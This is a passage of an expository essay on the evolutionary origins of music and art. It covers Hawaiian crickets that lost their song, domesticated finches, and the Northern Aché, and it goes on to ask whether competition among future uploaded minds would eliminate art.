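*Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* (Savage, Loui and colleagues, 2020) argues that music forms and strengthens bonds in groups of every size, from a parent and child to a large community. Many monkeys and apes maintain friendships by grooming one partner at a time. Savage and colleagues argue that this takes too long once a group has more than about 20 members, whereas a whole crowd can sing together. A steady beat and fixed pitches let each singer predict what the others will do, and the brain's reward system responds to successful predictions. Singing and dancing together also raise people's tolerance of pain, probably by releasing the body's own opioids. When experimenters gave dancers a drug that blocks opioids, dancing did not raise their pain tolerance.

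Under this theory, music could have started as a by-product. Savage and colleagues distinguish music, which cultures create, from "musicality", the biological capacity to make and enjoy it. People may have invented ways of making music, or found them through abilities that evolved for something else. If making music together then won them allies, selection would have favoured people who were keener on it and better at it, much as dairy farming favoured adults who could digest milk. Savage still holds that music evolved for social bonding, according to the University of Auckland's *Patrick Savage* (2026).

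The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* paired this paper with one by Mehr and colleagues, who think that music advertises bonds people have already formed by other means. They doubt that groups need music or grooming to hold them together, because the danger of predators would be enough. The link between grooming time and group size in primates also disappears when researchers control for other factors, such as whether a species lives on the ground. Hagen (2025), in *Proto music*, again disputed the evidence about grooming. Mehr and colleagues add that talking serves the same purpose with less effort, as when the coxswain of a racing boat shouts "row!" instead of singing it.

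Their most serious objection concerns people who take without giving. Suppose ten people sing together, and each then feels friendly enough to spend one unit of effort helping the others, who gain two units between them. Everyone spends one and receives two, for a net gain of one. If one of the ten is unmoved by the music, she still receives two but spends nothing, while the others each net only about 0.8. Selection would favour people like her until the friendliness disappeared.

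Savage and colleagues argue that bonding benefits the individual, because someone who bonds with more people gains more allies. This answers the objection only if allies notice who returns their help and drop those who don't. If people also use music to choose dependable partners, music is partly a signal, and Savage and colleagues regard bonding and signalling as compatible.

Mehr and colleagues trace group music to territorial calls. A stranger who hears several wolves howling at once can tell the minimum size of the pack. Well-coordinated music also shows that the performers have cooperated for a long time, because it takes practice. That information would deter enemies and attract other groups looking for allies. In a study of nearly 10,000 bird species, communal calling was associated with defending a territory more than twice as strongly as with stable social bonds. People also rate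 others as more formidable when they hear them marching in step, and this depends on how coordinated they sound rather than how close they seem. But an experiment with music gave a less clear result. Listeners thought better of a group whose instruments were in time than of one whose instruments were consistently out of time, but not than of one whose parts were scrambled.

Savage and colleagues suggest comparing how much synchrony increases bonding with how much it improves a group's image. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because bonding happens among the performers and the image forms among the audience. Both effects could be large, and their relative sizes today wouldn't show which one selection favoured in the past.

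Research on bonding has other problems. Mehr and colleagues warn that participants in most experiments can guess that singing is supposed to make them friendlier. In *Singing with strangers*, a 2026 study of 162 people in pairs, about 30 seconds of singing together made strangers feel more connected, but so did playing a card game for longer. How closely the singers' tuning matched made no significant difference. So singing may bond people quickly, but it isn't the only activity that bonds them, and the singing needn't be good. These findings don't count against Mehr and colleagues' own theory, which concerns the impression a performance makes on outsiders.

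A wider survey fits both theories. *Group singing is globally dominant* covers 5,776 recordings from 1,024 societies and 4,709 ethnographic texts from 60 societies, and group singing was more common than solo singing in both collections. But group singing had no consistent relationship with community size or social differentiation. This gives little support to Savage and colleagues' prediction that small, egalitarian societies would make more music that everyone joins in.

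Savage's team is preparing a much larger experiment, with 1,800 people at 60 sites, to compare how well singing, conversation and reciting lyrics bond groups. As part of the project, Jia, Purdy and Savage (2026) recorded 20 Mandarin speakers in Auckland for *Higher Pitch, Slower Tempo, and Greater Stability in Singing than in Conversation*. The speakers' singing was higher, slower and steadier in pitch than their conversation, which matches an earlier comparison across 55 languages. Slow, steady notes are easier to sing together, as the bonding theory requires. If singing also turns out to bond groups better than talking does, the argument that language makes music unnecessary will be much weaker.

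### Tastes that culture builds

Even if selection shaped musicality, it may not explain much about what people enjoy now. Since the early 2010s, a group of philosophers has developed "coevolutionary aesthetics", which treats taste as the joint product of biological and cultural evolution. They reject the idea of an innate aesthetic instinct with one purpose. A trait that arose for one reason, or for none, can later acquire a new function, and culture can then change what people use it for and what they like about it.

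Music has a shared basis but also varies by culture. Savage identified 18 features that are very common in the world's music, such as scales of seven or fewer notes and beats in groups of two or three. Yet *The Evolution of the Natural Desire for Music* describes an experiment in which about 600 people in the United States and China imagined stories for the same 32 instrumental pieces. One Chinese piece made some Americans think of cowboys and some Chinese listeners think of sorrow.

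In *Aesthetic Gadgets*, the philosopher Onerva Kiianlinna (2022) argues that even the ability to make aesthetic judgments may be something we learn from other people, using general abilities that we inherit. It could then be universal without being innate. This is hard to test. For other kinds of judgment, researchers can measure whether training makes people better at knowing when they are right, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a judgment of beauty is right. Kiianlinna also accepts that present methods may never reveal whether aesthetic judgment evolved for a purpose. If it is largely learned, though, a society could lose or acquire a taste without genetic change.

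### How far each art has an answer

Music now looks unlikely to be only a by-product of other abilities, although some of its components probably began that way. The case for a function of its own is strongest for songs sung to infants. Group music clearly has social effects, but researchers haven't established that it evolved to produce them. Much the same is true of dance, since experiments on moving in time have found similar social effects on performers and observers.

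The case for stories is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Experiments have found that stories produce small gains in understanding others, but this doesn't show that people who heard more stories left more descendants.

Pictures have had less attention, and Seghers (2015), in *Of Darwin and Other Demons*, notes that research on the evolution of taste has concentrated on landscapes and mates. One hypothesis is that people like half-open country with water, large trees and a long view because their ancestors did well on the African savanna. Two of its proponents, Gordon Orians and Judith Heerwagen, found matching preferences in Western landscape paintings and gardens. If they are right, a landscape painting is a kind of cheesecake for the eyes, since it gives us the view without the food and shelter that made the view worth liking. But Western painting is a narrow sample, and the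 hypothesis doesn't explain the appeal of abstract patterns.

Mendoza Straffon suggested that ornament began as a badge of identity. If so, it only had to be recognisable, yet people work hard to make their ornaments beautiful.

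## What happens to song, ornament and dance when the pressures on them change?

We can't tell how long a display will last under new conditions just from knowing how it began. But researchers have watched or reconstructed what happened in a few cases where conditions changed. A Hawaiian cricket largely fell silent in less than a decade. A cage bird developed a more complex song than its wild ancestors had, and a people in Paraguay lost their dances and lullabies. These cases aren't close models of minds that copy or edit themselves, but they show that a display can disappear for quite different reasons and that an easier life can make a display richer.

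### A song that became too dangerous

Male Pacific field crickets sing by rubbing their wings together, and females follow the sound to find them in the dark. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly also finds the males by their song. The fly, *Ormia ochracea*, comes from North America, and biologists first recorded it on the islands in 1989. It leaves larvae on the singing male. The larvae burrow into his body, feed on him, and often kill him when they come out about a week later.

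Around 2003, researchers on the island of Kauai discovered male crickets with a mutation now called "flatwing". It removes the parts of the wing that produce sound, so flatwing males make the motions of singing silently. *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* (Zhang, Rayner and colleagues, 2021) reports that in one Kauai population, flatwing males went from absent to over 95% of all males in about 20 to 30 generations. Other researchers estimate that it took fewer than 20. The crickets have about four generations a year, so either estimate means less than ten years. Silent males soon appeared on two more islands. After comparing the genomes of 70 crickets, Zhang and colleagues concluded that different mutations had silenced males on different islands.

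Field trials show that the fly still exerts strong selection against singing. Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, set out traps after sunset at 11 sites on three islands. In each trial, half the traps played cricket song for ten minutes and the other half stayed silent. Over 489 trials, the traps with song attracted 415 flies and the silent ones attracted one. In earlier dissections of wild crickets, more than 30% of males able to sing carried larvae, compared with fewer than 1% of flatwing males.

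However, silent males have more difficulty attracting mates, because females use the song to find and compare males. An earlier study had estimated that this difficulty reduces a silent male's reproductive success to about 0.61 of a singer's. To weigh this against the danger from flies, Rayner and colleagues assumed that a silent male can breed for about 29 days, and calculated that flies cut this to about 16.5 days for the average singer. Silence therefore gives a male an advantage only where flies shorten a singer's breeding life to less than 0.61 times 29 days, or about 18 days.

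By this calculation, silent males do about 27% better than singers on average. They do more than twice as well at the most dangerous site, but about 40% worse at another, where 36 trials attracted a single fly and many males still sing. The researchers had to take the crickets' lifespan and the deadliness of the larvae from studies of related species, so the ranking of the sites is more reliable than the exact values.

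Unlike the art that Alexander's rats lost, the crickets' song was useful, but it disappeared because a new danger outweighed its benefit. So even if art proved useful to its makers, for instance as a costly signal, that wouldn't guarantee its survival, because the disadvantages of making it can change suddenly. The variation between sites is more encouraging, since it suggests that a display can survive where the pressure is weak.

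Losing the song may also have harmed the crickets as a group. Genetic estimates suggest that the number of breeding crickets fell steeply around the time the fly arrived and kept falling as silence spread. In recent surveys, Rayner and colleagues found no crickets at two sites where they had once been dense. The fly is the obvious cause, but crickets of both sexes invest more in reproduction if they grow up hearing song, so silence could have made the decline worse. The genetic data can't separate the two effects.

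A population can survive total silence, though. For years, silent male crickets on Kauai waited near the few remaining singers and intercepted the females they attracted. *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution* (Zhang, Blaxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the last singers disappeared from this population between 2017 and 2018, which ended the tactic. The population has continued to thrive. Crickets that live in silence move around more, and the females become less choosy, which presumably helps the sexes to meet.

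### Females that still answer the old song

A silent male cricket can leave offspring only if some females will accept him, and Hawaiian females are unusually accepting. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* (Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) cites staged encounters in which these females mated with 40% to 50% of silent males. Their tolerance may have evolved before the fly arrived. When a few crickets settle a new island, a very choosy female may never find a male she will accept, so selection should favour less choosy females.

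Welsh and colleagues tested which songs females would approach from a distance. They collected females from Australia, French Polynesia and Hawaii, placed each at one end of an arena, and played her the ancestral song, two newer Hawaiian songs and a silent control. They then repeated the test with females raised in the laboratory without any song. The collected Australian and Polynesian females rejected most songs, but those raised in the laboratory were much more responsive. Hawaiian females responded strongly to the ancestral song and one of the new ones in both tests. They seem to have kept their attraction to song but lost the ability to become choosy when circumstances allow it.

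Some of these Hawaiian females came from Kauai, where more than 95% of males had been silent for at least 60 generations, so the females' response to song had lasted long after most males there stopped singing. Walking towards a loudspeaker isn't evidence that a cricket enjoys what it hears. Still, the result supports one of the more hopeful possibilities for our descendants, that pressure might stop them making art without removing the taste that would let them start again.

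The crickets have already had something like a new start. Researchers found males on the island of Molokai whose altered wings make a soft purr. By about 2017, purring males were noticeable in other populations too, including some whose males had been silent. Tinghitella, Broder and colleagues (2021), in *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal*, tested how females and flies responded to the new sound.

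| Sound played | Female crickets that approached | Flies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral song | 78.3% | 47 |
| Purring | 19.1% | 1 |
| White noise | 9.2% | 0 |

The purr attracts far fewer females than the old song does, but about twice as many as meaningless noise, and it attracts almost no flies. Females as a group had no clear favourite among the purrs. Each recording attracted between 17% and 21% of them, although individual females differed a great deal. Tinghitella and colleagues conclude that the purr spread before females had developed a shared taste for it. Apparently, a display can start to spread when its audience merely tolerates it, as long as it does its maker little harm.

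Purring may not stay safe for the crickets. Wikle, Broder and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and behavioral evolution in an eavesdropper with a rapidly evolving host*, found that flies in Hawaii have evolved more sensitive neural and behavioural responses to the crickets' new songs. According to Atmos' *'A Quiet Place' Is the Lived Reality for These Hawaiian Insects*, the researchers accept that the new songs may not have caused this change. The flies' hearing could have changed by chance, or improved earlier, when they first reached Hawaii and needed a new host.

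### Ornaments are easily lost

The crickets are an extreme case of a common pattern, the loss of sexually selected traits. Biologists studying sexual selection have mostly tried to explain how elaborate male traits arise. *Widespread loss of sexually selected traits* (Wiens 2001) reviews studies that used the family trees of living species to infer which ancestors probably had an ornament. These studies showed that ornaments have disappeared many times, and that losses can be much more common than gains, because an ornament that evolved once in a common ancestor can later disappear separately in many of the species descended from it.

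Counts like these depend on how well the tree and the ancestors' traits are known, and they don't show why an ornament disappeared. But they are evidence against the idea that mate choice will sustain a display indefinitely once it has produced one. If human art did begin in courtship, that would do little to protect it.

An ornament can also disappear without any new danger. Lahti (2009) used the term "relaxed selection" for the weakening or removal of a pressure that had helped to maintain a trait. Mutations that damage the trait then do less harm to their carriers, so they can accumulate. If the trait is also a burden, individuals without it gain an advantage. The review's examples include sticklebacks (small fish) that have lost their armour. In at least one bird, though, song became more elaborate after people began to feed it, protect it and choose its mates.

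### Richer song in captivity

The Bengalese finch is a domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, a small Asian songbird. Breeders in Japan have kept it for about 250 years. Thomas and Kirby (2018), in *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, say the breeders selected for white plumage, whereas Lesch and Fitch (2024), in *The domestication of the larynx*, say the breeders selected birds that reproduced well in captivity. All four agree that nobody bred the finch for its song.

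Yet the song changed a great deal. A wild munia sings a simple, repetitive song, while a Bengalese finch sings its notes in a varying order that is much harder to predict. When researchers had chicks of each kind raised by foster parents of the other, the munia chicks copied songs closely but could learn only a narrow range. The Bengalese chicks could learn a wider range, but copied less exactly and added variations of their own. As a result, individual Bengalese finches differ more from one another than munias do, and a finch's song depends more on which birds it heard when young.

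The anthropologist Terrence Deacon explains this by relaxed selection, meaning that captivity removed several pressures that had kept the song simple in the wild. One was probably the need to be recognised. A munia that mates with a closely related species may have infertile offspring, so it helps if all the males of its own species sing a similar song. In captivity, the breeder prevents such mistakes. A comparison of three wild populations in Taiwan supports this explanation, because munias had more complex songs where there were fewer closely related species. Captivity can't explain that pattern, although three populations are a small sample.

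Another explanation is lower stress. High levels of the hormone corticosterone can hinder the development of brain areas used for song, and Bengalese finches have less of it than munias. The difference remains even when the munias grow up in captivity, so it is a feature of the domesticated line and not just an effect of regular meals. Farias-Virgens, Peede and colleagues (2025), in *To Tame a Songbird*, compared the genomes of 11 birds of each kind. In the munias they found signs of selection on genes related to stress and aggression, which were weaker or absent in the finches. The finches had signs of selection on genes related to motivation and reward. But small captive populations also change a lot by chance, and comparing genomes doesn't show that these changes altered the song.

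The two explanations are compatible, since a safer life could have reduced selection for a strong stress response, which let the song develop further. Neither fully explains why the song became elaborate instead of merely sloppy. Female preference may help explain this, since both munia and Bengalese females prefer complex songs, and pairs of Bengalese finches breed more successfully when the male has one. If so, the preference existed before domestication, and captivity removed the pressures that had kept wild males from satisfying it.

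This limits what we can learn from the finches about an easier future, because comfort alone might not have enriched their song if the females had been indifferent to it. "Richer" here also means more varied and less predictable, not necessarily more beautiful. But the change may not be limited to one species. Lesch and Fitch describe a study of canaries in which lines bred only for their looks showed some of the same changes in song as lines bred for singing.

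The finches are also relevant to artificial minds whose reproduction humans control, because the finch breeders ignored song and got more of it. A breeder's neglect therefore doesn't have to eliminate art. The fate of an ignored trait seems to depend on which other pressures the breeder removes and whether anything in the animals still favours the trait.

### A people without dances or lullabies

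Human art is also vulnerable because each generation has to learn much of it from the one before. Between 1977 and 2020, the anthropologist Kim Hill spent more than 120 months living with the Northern Aché, a hunter-gatherer people in the forests of eastern Paraguay. He never saw them dance or heard them sing to a baby, and other researchers who studied them reported neither. Hill published these observations in 2025 with Manvir Singh, whose earlier research had supported the view that dance and lullabies are universal.

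Northern Aché adults did sing, but alone, the men mostly about hunting and the women mostly about dead relatives. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* (2025) includes Hill's translation of a song that Felipa Japegi performed in 1978. In it she remembers her father cutting down palm trees and sings, "I don't hear his axe anymore." So the Northern Aché had kept the capacity for song and the wish to express grief through it, but they lacked the two kinds of music that are most basic in theories of bonding and infant care.

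The Northern Aché probably once danced and sang to their children. Genetic evidence links them to earlier farming communities whose other descendants still do both. The Southern Aché, their close relatives, play flutes and dance together. The Northern Aché also appear to have lost farming, shamanism and the ability to make fire, according to Arizona State University's *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025). They kept fires going by carrying burning sticks from place to place. Making fire would still have been useful to them, so its loss suggests that something had interrupted the teaching of skills in general.

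Singh and Hill think the most likely cause is a series of population collapses. A collapse can erase a practice that nobody wanted to abandon. Suppose one in twenty adults knows a dance well enough to teach it, so a community of a thousand adults has about fifty teachers. If disease and violence leave twenty adults alive at random, the chance that none of them can teach the dance is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

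This explains the loss of a specialised dance better than the loss of lullabies, which most parents presumably knew. Losing lullabies would take a longer disruption, or one that changed how parents behaved. Singh and Hill also allow that dance and lullabies may have disappeared when the Northern Aché moved onto reservations in the twentieth century. Puberty ceremonies and hunting magic vanished during that period, and some elders can still describe them. In either case the Northern Aché lost these arts through upheaval, and there is no sign that families who sang to their babies left fewer descendants than those who didn't.

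The case also shows that people may not reinvent an art even when they need it. Aché parents calmed their crying babies with playful speech, funny faces, tickling and giggling. Singh points out that lullabies would presumably have helped, since experiments show that they soothe infants, yet Hill observed none in more than four decades. In UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren't universal human behaviors*, Singh says that these findings don't rule out genetic adaptations for dancing or for responding to lullabies, but that such practices depend on cultural transmission much more than many researchers had supposed.

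Uploads would be less exposed to this kind of accident in one respect, because a copy keeps whatever the original knew. But if most of them descended from a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, any art that none of those people had learned would survive only in recordings or in the memories of others. Anyone hoping to revive it would still need the capacity and the taste for it. The Northern Aché may well have kept both. Singh and Hill note that people may have introduced dance and lullabies to them since 2020, as more Paraguayan missionaries arrived.

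## Why might competition among future minds remove art?

The Northern Aché lost their dances and lullabies through disaster, but Nick Bostrom worried that art could also disappear from a society that was working efficiently. His 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a possible society of uploads called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People today enjoy art, games, dancing and conversation for their own sake, presumably because these tastes once helped our ancestors leave children. The same tastes may not help an upload. Uploads might compete best by doing non-stop, repetitive work, and selection would then favour those who did it and wanted nothing else. Bostrom thought this world would have lost much of what makes life worthwhile, even if all the workers were conscious.

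Bostrom argued that we have no good reason to be confident that competition among future minds won't remove art, though he didn't predict that it would. Most of his argument concerns why the present is a poor guide to the future.

### Why art's survival today proves little

Humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that our inherited tastes aren't the ones that would leave the most descendants under present conditions. If they were, men would compete to donate to sperm banks, and few couples would use contraception to have a smaller family than they could afford. Until selection removes them, a rich society can keep many habits that leave its members with fewer descendants. So the fact that art is thriving now doesn't show that it helps people leave more descendants.

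Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives two reasons to think this situation is temporary. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too quickly for the most competitive way of life under one technology to take over before the next arrives, but there will be time for this if technology ever settles down. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel likewise suggests, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), that today's falling birth rates may be temporary.

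Assadi's main historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi thinks most people would have refused the change if they had been able to choose.

The example shows that competition can spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. But it also raises a difficulty for Bostrom's scenario, because most farmers lived close to subsistence for thousands of years and still sang, carved and told stories. Perhaps their art was useful to them, or evolution couldn't remove the liking for it without damaging other abilities, or there wasn't enough time for it to disappear. Poverty alone didn't end art, so if art disappears among uploads, the cause must be something farmers didn't face.

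### Wages when workers can be copied

One difference is that uploads could multiply quickly. Like Hanson with his contract lawyer, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think copying could drive pay down. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, they say it could fall as far as "machine subsistence", which may be too little for a human to live on.

Suppose an upload earns 100 a month and pays 98 for hardware and electricity, which leaves 2 to spend on music. If competition from copies reduces her wage to 98, she can no longer afford music, however much she loves it, unless it makes her work more valuable.

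Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a deleted digital mind can be replaced immediately by a copy of the newest edition. A slightly more productive type of mind could therefore take over an occupation in the time it takes to install, whereas farmers with a slight advantage needed many generations to displace their neighbours.

Workers may not get to decide what they enjoy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that the owners of capital could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. They would choose whichever mood made the most money. That might be joyful eagerness, which would give the workers very pleasant lives. It might also be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes, since cheerful minds may be more prone to flights of fancy that most employers don't want. Bostrom doesn't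 claim to know which mood would be more profitable. Owners could also adjust a worker's feeling for music to make the most money.

Beautiful surroundings are safer, because virtual scenery is cheap, and Bostrom and Hanson both think uploads might have plenty of it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, a reader objected that if the scenery distracted workers at all, those who cared about it would lose out to those who didn't. Hanson agreed that it mustn't be too distracting, but thought it could still be luxurious. This suggests that art people can enjoy while working, such as a painted ceiling, would last longer than art that needs their full attention, such as a string quartet.

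### Why showing off may not save art

If art is a costly signal, future minds might keep making it to impress one another. Bostrom took this possibility seriously but gave three reasons it may not be enough to preserve art.

One reason is that reproduction may be asexual, which would leave art with no role in courtship. Schwitzgebel more hopefully suggests that sexual selection among superintelligent minds might favour great artistic taste. That could happen if such minds chose partners and combined their traits to make offspring, but a worker with a proven record has an obvious reason to copy itself exactly instead. However these minds reproduce, art would still have employers, lenders and allies as audiences.

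Bostrom's second reason applies to those audiences too. An auditor might verify a mind's abilities with fewer resources than a display would require, by examining its record, testing it in a simulation or inspecting its code. Lenders, for example, already rely more on borrowers' accounts than on how they dress.

In the earlier signalling example, being taken for able was worth 10, and the smallest display that kept out bluffers used up about 3.33 of that for an able individual, leaving 6.67. Suppose an auditor can certify ability for 0.5. An able individual who uses the auditor gains 9.5, which is 2.83 more than before. The less able gain nothing from an audit, because it would expose them. The display is still evidence of ability, but a certificate proves ability just as well and uses up less.

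The audit is the better option here only because this display was fairly costly. In the other version of the example, where bluffing was ten times as costly, an honest display cost the able only about 0.33, less than the audit, so the display would survive. Art that is easy for the able and nearly impossible for anyone else is therefore much less exposed to Bostrom's objection than art that requires a sacrifice from everyone.

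People also use audits less than we might expect from the argument. Hardly anyone shows a bank statement to a potential partner, although it would be better evidence of wealth than an expensive dinner. The first person to try it would look odd, which would count against them, and a dinner also shows manners and taste. A new kind of society might not inherit these conventions, but it would still need ways to judge qualities that don't appear in accounts.

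Inspecting a mind's code may be less reliable than it sounds. Assadi notes that if future AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be hardly easier to understand than our brains are. He also describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write software that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The winning code looked harmless but could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material. If cheats can fool auditors this way, a difficult live performance may still be useful evidence.

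Bostrom's third reason is that the displays that survive may be worthless. A nightingale's song and a toad's croak are both mating calls, and the nightingale's gains no evolutionary advantage from sounding more beautiful to us. Future minds might prove their resources by wasting energy or solving pointless puzzles. The computers that maintain Bitcoin already do something like this. A world could be full of displays that reliably prove their makers' resources and contain nothing we would recognise as art.

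This last reason concerns value more than survival, and it assumes that our own taste is a fair standard. But it shows that art can't be adequately defended by saying that minds will always need to impress each other. Bostrom makes a related point about happiness. Humans may have evolved to be more cheerful than is efficient because cheerfulness was a sign to others that they were healthy and well liked. If so, the future of cheerfulness may depend on whether it keeps that social function.

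### How a small cost adds up

Suppose two lineages of minds start equal in size, and only one makes art. In each round of copying, making art reduces that lineage's growth factor to 1% below the other's. After n rounds, the art-makers' share of the total is 0.99^n / (1 + 0.99^n), which is about 27% after 100 rounds and 0.65% after 500.

The disadvantage can be much larger than 1%. In the signalling example, those who kept displaying gained a net 6.67, while those who used the auditor gained a net 9.5. If each lineage grew in proportion to these gains, the displayers' share would fall from half to under 3% in ten rounds.

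A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less art, though. Suppose the lineage without art grows by 5% per round, so the art-makers grow by 3.95%. After 100 rounds, the art-makers are 48 times as numerous as at the start, although their share has fallen by almost half. What happens next depends on whether there is still room to grow and whether the lineages can take each other's resources.

| After round 100 | Art-makers' share at round 500 | Their number, compared with the start |
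|---|---|---|
| Both lineages keep growing | 0.65% | About 260 million times |
| Growth stops, and the lineages still compete for the same resources | 0.65% | About 1.2 times |
| Growth stops, and each lineage keeps what it has | 27% | 48 times |

If there is always more room, the art-makers become a tiny minority in a universe with far more art than ours. If the world is full and its resources remain open to competition, their numbers fall, and by round 1,000 less than a hundredth of the original number remain. But if growth stops and property is secure, selection stops too, and the art-makers can spend their resources on music indefinitely without declining.

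A population can't keep doubling at regular intervals forever, because it would eventually outgrow its resources. Schwitzgebel imagines descendants who spread outwards at 99.99% of the speed of light and use 99.99% of the energy they reach. Their resources would still be finite, and the volume they could reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than the population would grow. Schwitzgebel also doubts that a future without reproductive competition would be stable, because a single lineage that multiplies exponentially would start the competition again.

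*ems evolve* (2017), a blog post about Bostrom's worry, is more optimistic about what happens once growth ends. After minds have turned all the nearby matter into efficient computers and sent probes to the rest of the universe, they have no good reason to keep working and can devote everything to fun. The post gives two exceptions. Minds with hostile neighbours might have to work constantly to defend themselves. The tiny disadvantage of storing the instructions for valuing fun could also add up over the many cycles of reproduction needed to settle other galaxies, until no minds that wanted fun were left.

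The second exception needs a very large number of cycles. A population that doubles 100 times becomes about 10^30 times as large. If art-makers start as half the population and art reduces their growth by 1% per doubling, they still make up 27% after those 100 doublings. If it reduces their growth by only 0.01%, they make up 49.75%, and it takes about 10,000 cycles to bring them down to 27%. Expansion alone is therefore unlikely to eliminate a taste that slows growth only slightly. The danger would be greater afterwards, if minds went on replacing one another for a very long time in a full world.

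Secure property then becomes crucial. *Superintelligence 18* suggests that even biological humans could do well in a world of digital minds if they owned capital, kept most of it and limited their population. But a reader pointed out that less efficient groups would have to defend their property against more efficient ones, who might attack with weapons, hacking, persuasion or politics. Groups that spent less on art would have more resources for such conflicts.

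### Minds that can edit themselves

Besides multiplying faster than farmers, uploads might be able to change their own minds directly. Scott Alexander, writing in 2014 while reading *Superintelligence*, thought this would make the outcome much worse. He argued that minds competing at subsistence, and able to edit themselves and each other, will remove everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies, because any disadvantage that isn't balanced by an advantage is fatal. A mind with savings can indulge itself only until the savings run out or its rivals catch up. Alexander warned that the later parts of his essay were closer to science fiction, and he thought a singleton more likely than this kind of competition.

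Editing minds matters most if art is a by-product of useful abilities, because editing could remove the pleasure in music and keep those abilities. An uploaded person could make a copy of herself without the pleasure, compare the copy's earnings with her own, and keep the change if the copy earned more. If the copy was slower or more depressed, she could try a smaller change.

Small changes are also easier to accept. An upload who would never agree to give up music might agree to stop liking brass bands. *ems evolve* explains that giving up a millionth of what you care about to double the rest looks like an excellent trade, and still does the next time. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", another scenario from Bostrom's 2004 paper, uploads hand over one mental function after another to more efficient modules until nobody conscious is left.

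But minds could also use editing to protect their tastes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that people able to choose their own beliefs and preferences could make them permanent. Its examples are a religious zealot and a political extremist, but a music lover could do the same. She would then not be tempted to give up music, but her descendants could still be outnumbered. If their love of music made them grow 1% more slowly than their rivals, making it permanent would not close that gap.

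Hanson expects selection to change our descendants' motives as well as their behaviour. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that, with enough further evolution, they will know explicitly that they value having more descendants. Our present values are a mix of habits and desires that only roughly serve this end. A mind that pursued it directly would cope better with new and varied conditions. Such a mind might well sing, but only as long as singing helped it to reproduce, so art could continue after everyone had stopped caring about it for its own sake.

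Hanson adds that a habit can spread for a while even though it harms those who spread it. His example is someone whose actions make purple more common. If that person's other traits reproduce less than rival traits, eventually too few such people will be left to promote purple, and it will probably decline. Similarly, growing audiences for music wouldn't show that music was secure if the lineages that made it were shrinking.

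*Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises several replies to Alexander by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, including that real competition is never perfect and that conditions change too much for any strategy to stay the best. These are good objections to the idea that every disadvantage is fatal, but weaker ones to the idea that competition would gradually remove art, because even an average disadvantage of 1% adds up. Luck could outweigh it in a small population, but probably not among billions of minds. Changing conditions would help art more if they sometimes gave its makers an advantage, for instance because a mind with wide interests adapts better to a new kind of work.

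### A limit to what art can prove

Hanson has also argued that even successful displays have only limited value. He was responding to a challenge from his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson had often told Caplan that humanity would discover all useful science and technology within the next million years. Caplan asked on Econlib (2010) whether Hanson would also say that there is only so much interesting art to create, and that we would have created it by then.

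Hanson replied that our descendants would never run out of new stories and pictures, because there are far too many possible combinations. But each new work would have close substitutes among billions of older ones. Apart from the pleasure of novelty, creatures like us would gain hardly more from the latest million works than from the million before.

He doubted that competition would produce minds that gain more and more from increasingly rare works. He argued that humans evolved to value rare and difficult combinations because finding them showed useful abilities. If those abilities have an upper limit, so does the value of demonstrating them. Much of that value is also relative, since one artist's gain in standing is another's loss.

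Art need not disappear just because its value is limited. If being thought able is always worth 10 and proving it through music uses up 3.33 of that, musicians can keep playing forever. Art is in more danger if everyone reaches the highest possible ability, because a display can separate the able from the less able only while they differ. After that, no one would have anything left to prove. Copying minds would have a similar effect much sooner. A thousand copies of one well-known lawyer could share her reputation, at least until their experiences made them different.

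Andy Wood, a reader of Caplan's post, gave a more directly Darwinian version of the argument. He predicted that over millions of years, our descendants would try so many scientific and artistic creations that they would settle on those that most helped them reproduce and ignore or forget the rest. Another reader answered that rock stars have no trouble finding partners. Wood replied that he had never called all creativity a waste of time, and that he expected only the useful works to survive. Such a society might still have songs that calmed its workers or sold its products, but it would have no reason to write more.

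### What each theory of art predicts

The theories of why humans make art lead to different predictions about uploads that compete and copy themselves.

| What art was for, or where it came from | What competition would probably do to it |
|---|---|
| Showing good genes to mates | Remove it, unless minds still choose partners and mix their traits |
| Showing ability, wealth or reliability | Keep it until an audit is cheaper and as trustworthy |
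| Runaway selection | Remove it, because the taste and the ornament spread through mating |
| A by-product of hearing, speech and intelligence | Keep it until someone can remove it without harming them |
| Practice for useful skills | Keep only what teaches something that minds can't copy |
| Soothing infants and showing them attention | Remove it, because copies begin life as adults |
| Forming and strengthening bonds | Keep it among strangers, but perhaps not among copies of one mind |
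| Advertising the strength of a group | Keep it until groups can inspect each other |
| Learning a taste from other people | Let it disappear or return without any change in inherited abilities |

These predictions cover what selection would favour, but not how long the change would take. A single art may belong in several rows.

Studies of living people have given little support to the idea that art advertises good genes, so the end of courtship may matter less than Bostrom's argument suggests. The case for an evolved function is strongest for songs to infants, but uploads would have no infants, so that function would be among the first to disappear. Adult uploads would still have the pleasure in melody that evolved through such songs. That pleasure would then be much like a by-product, and whether it survived selection among uploads would depend on how hard it was to remove.

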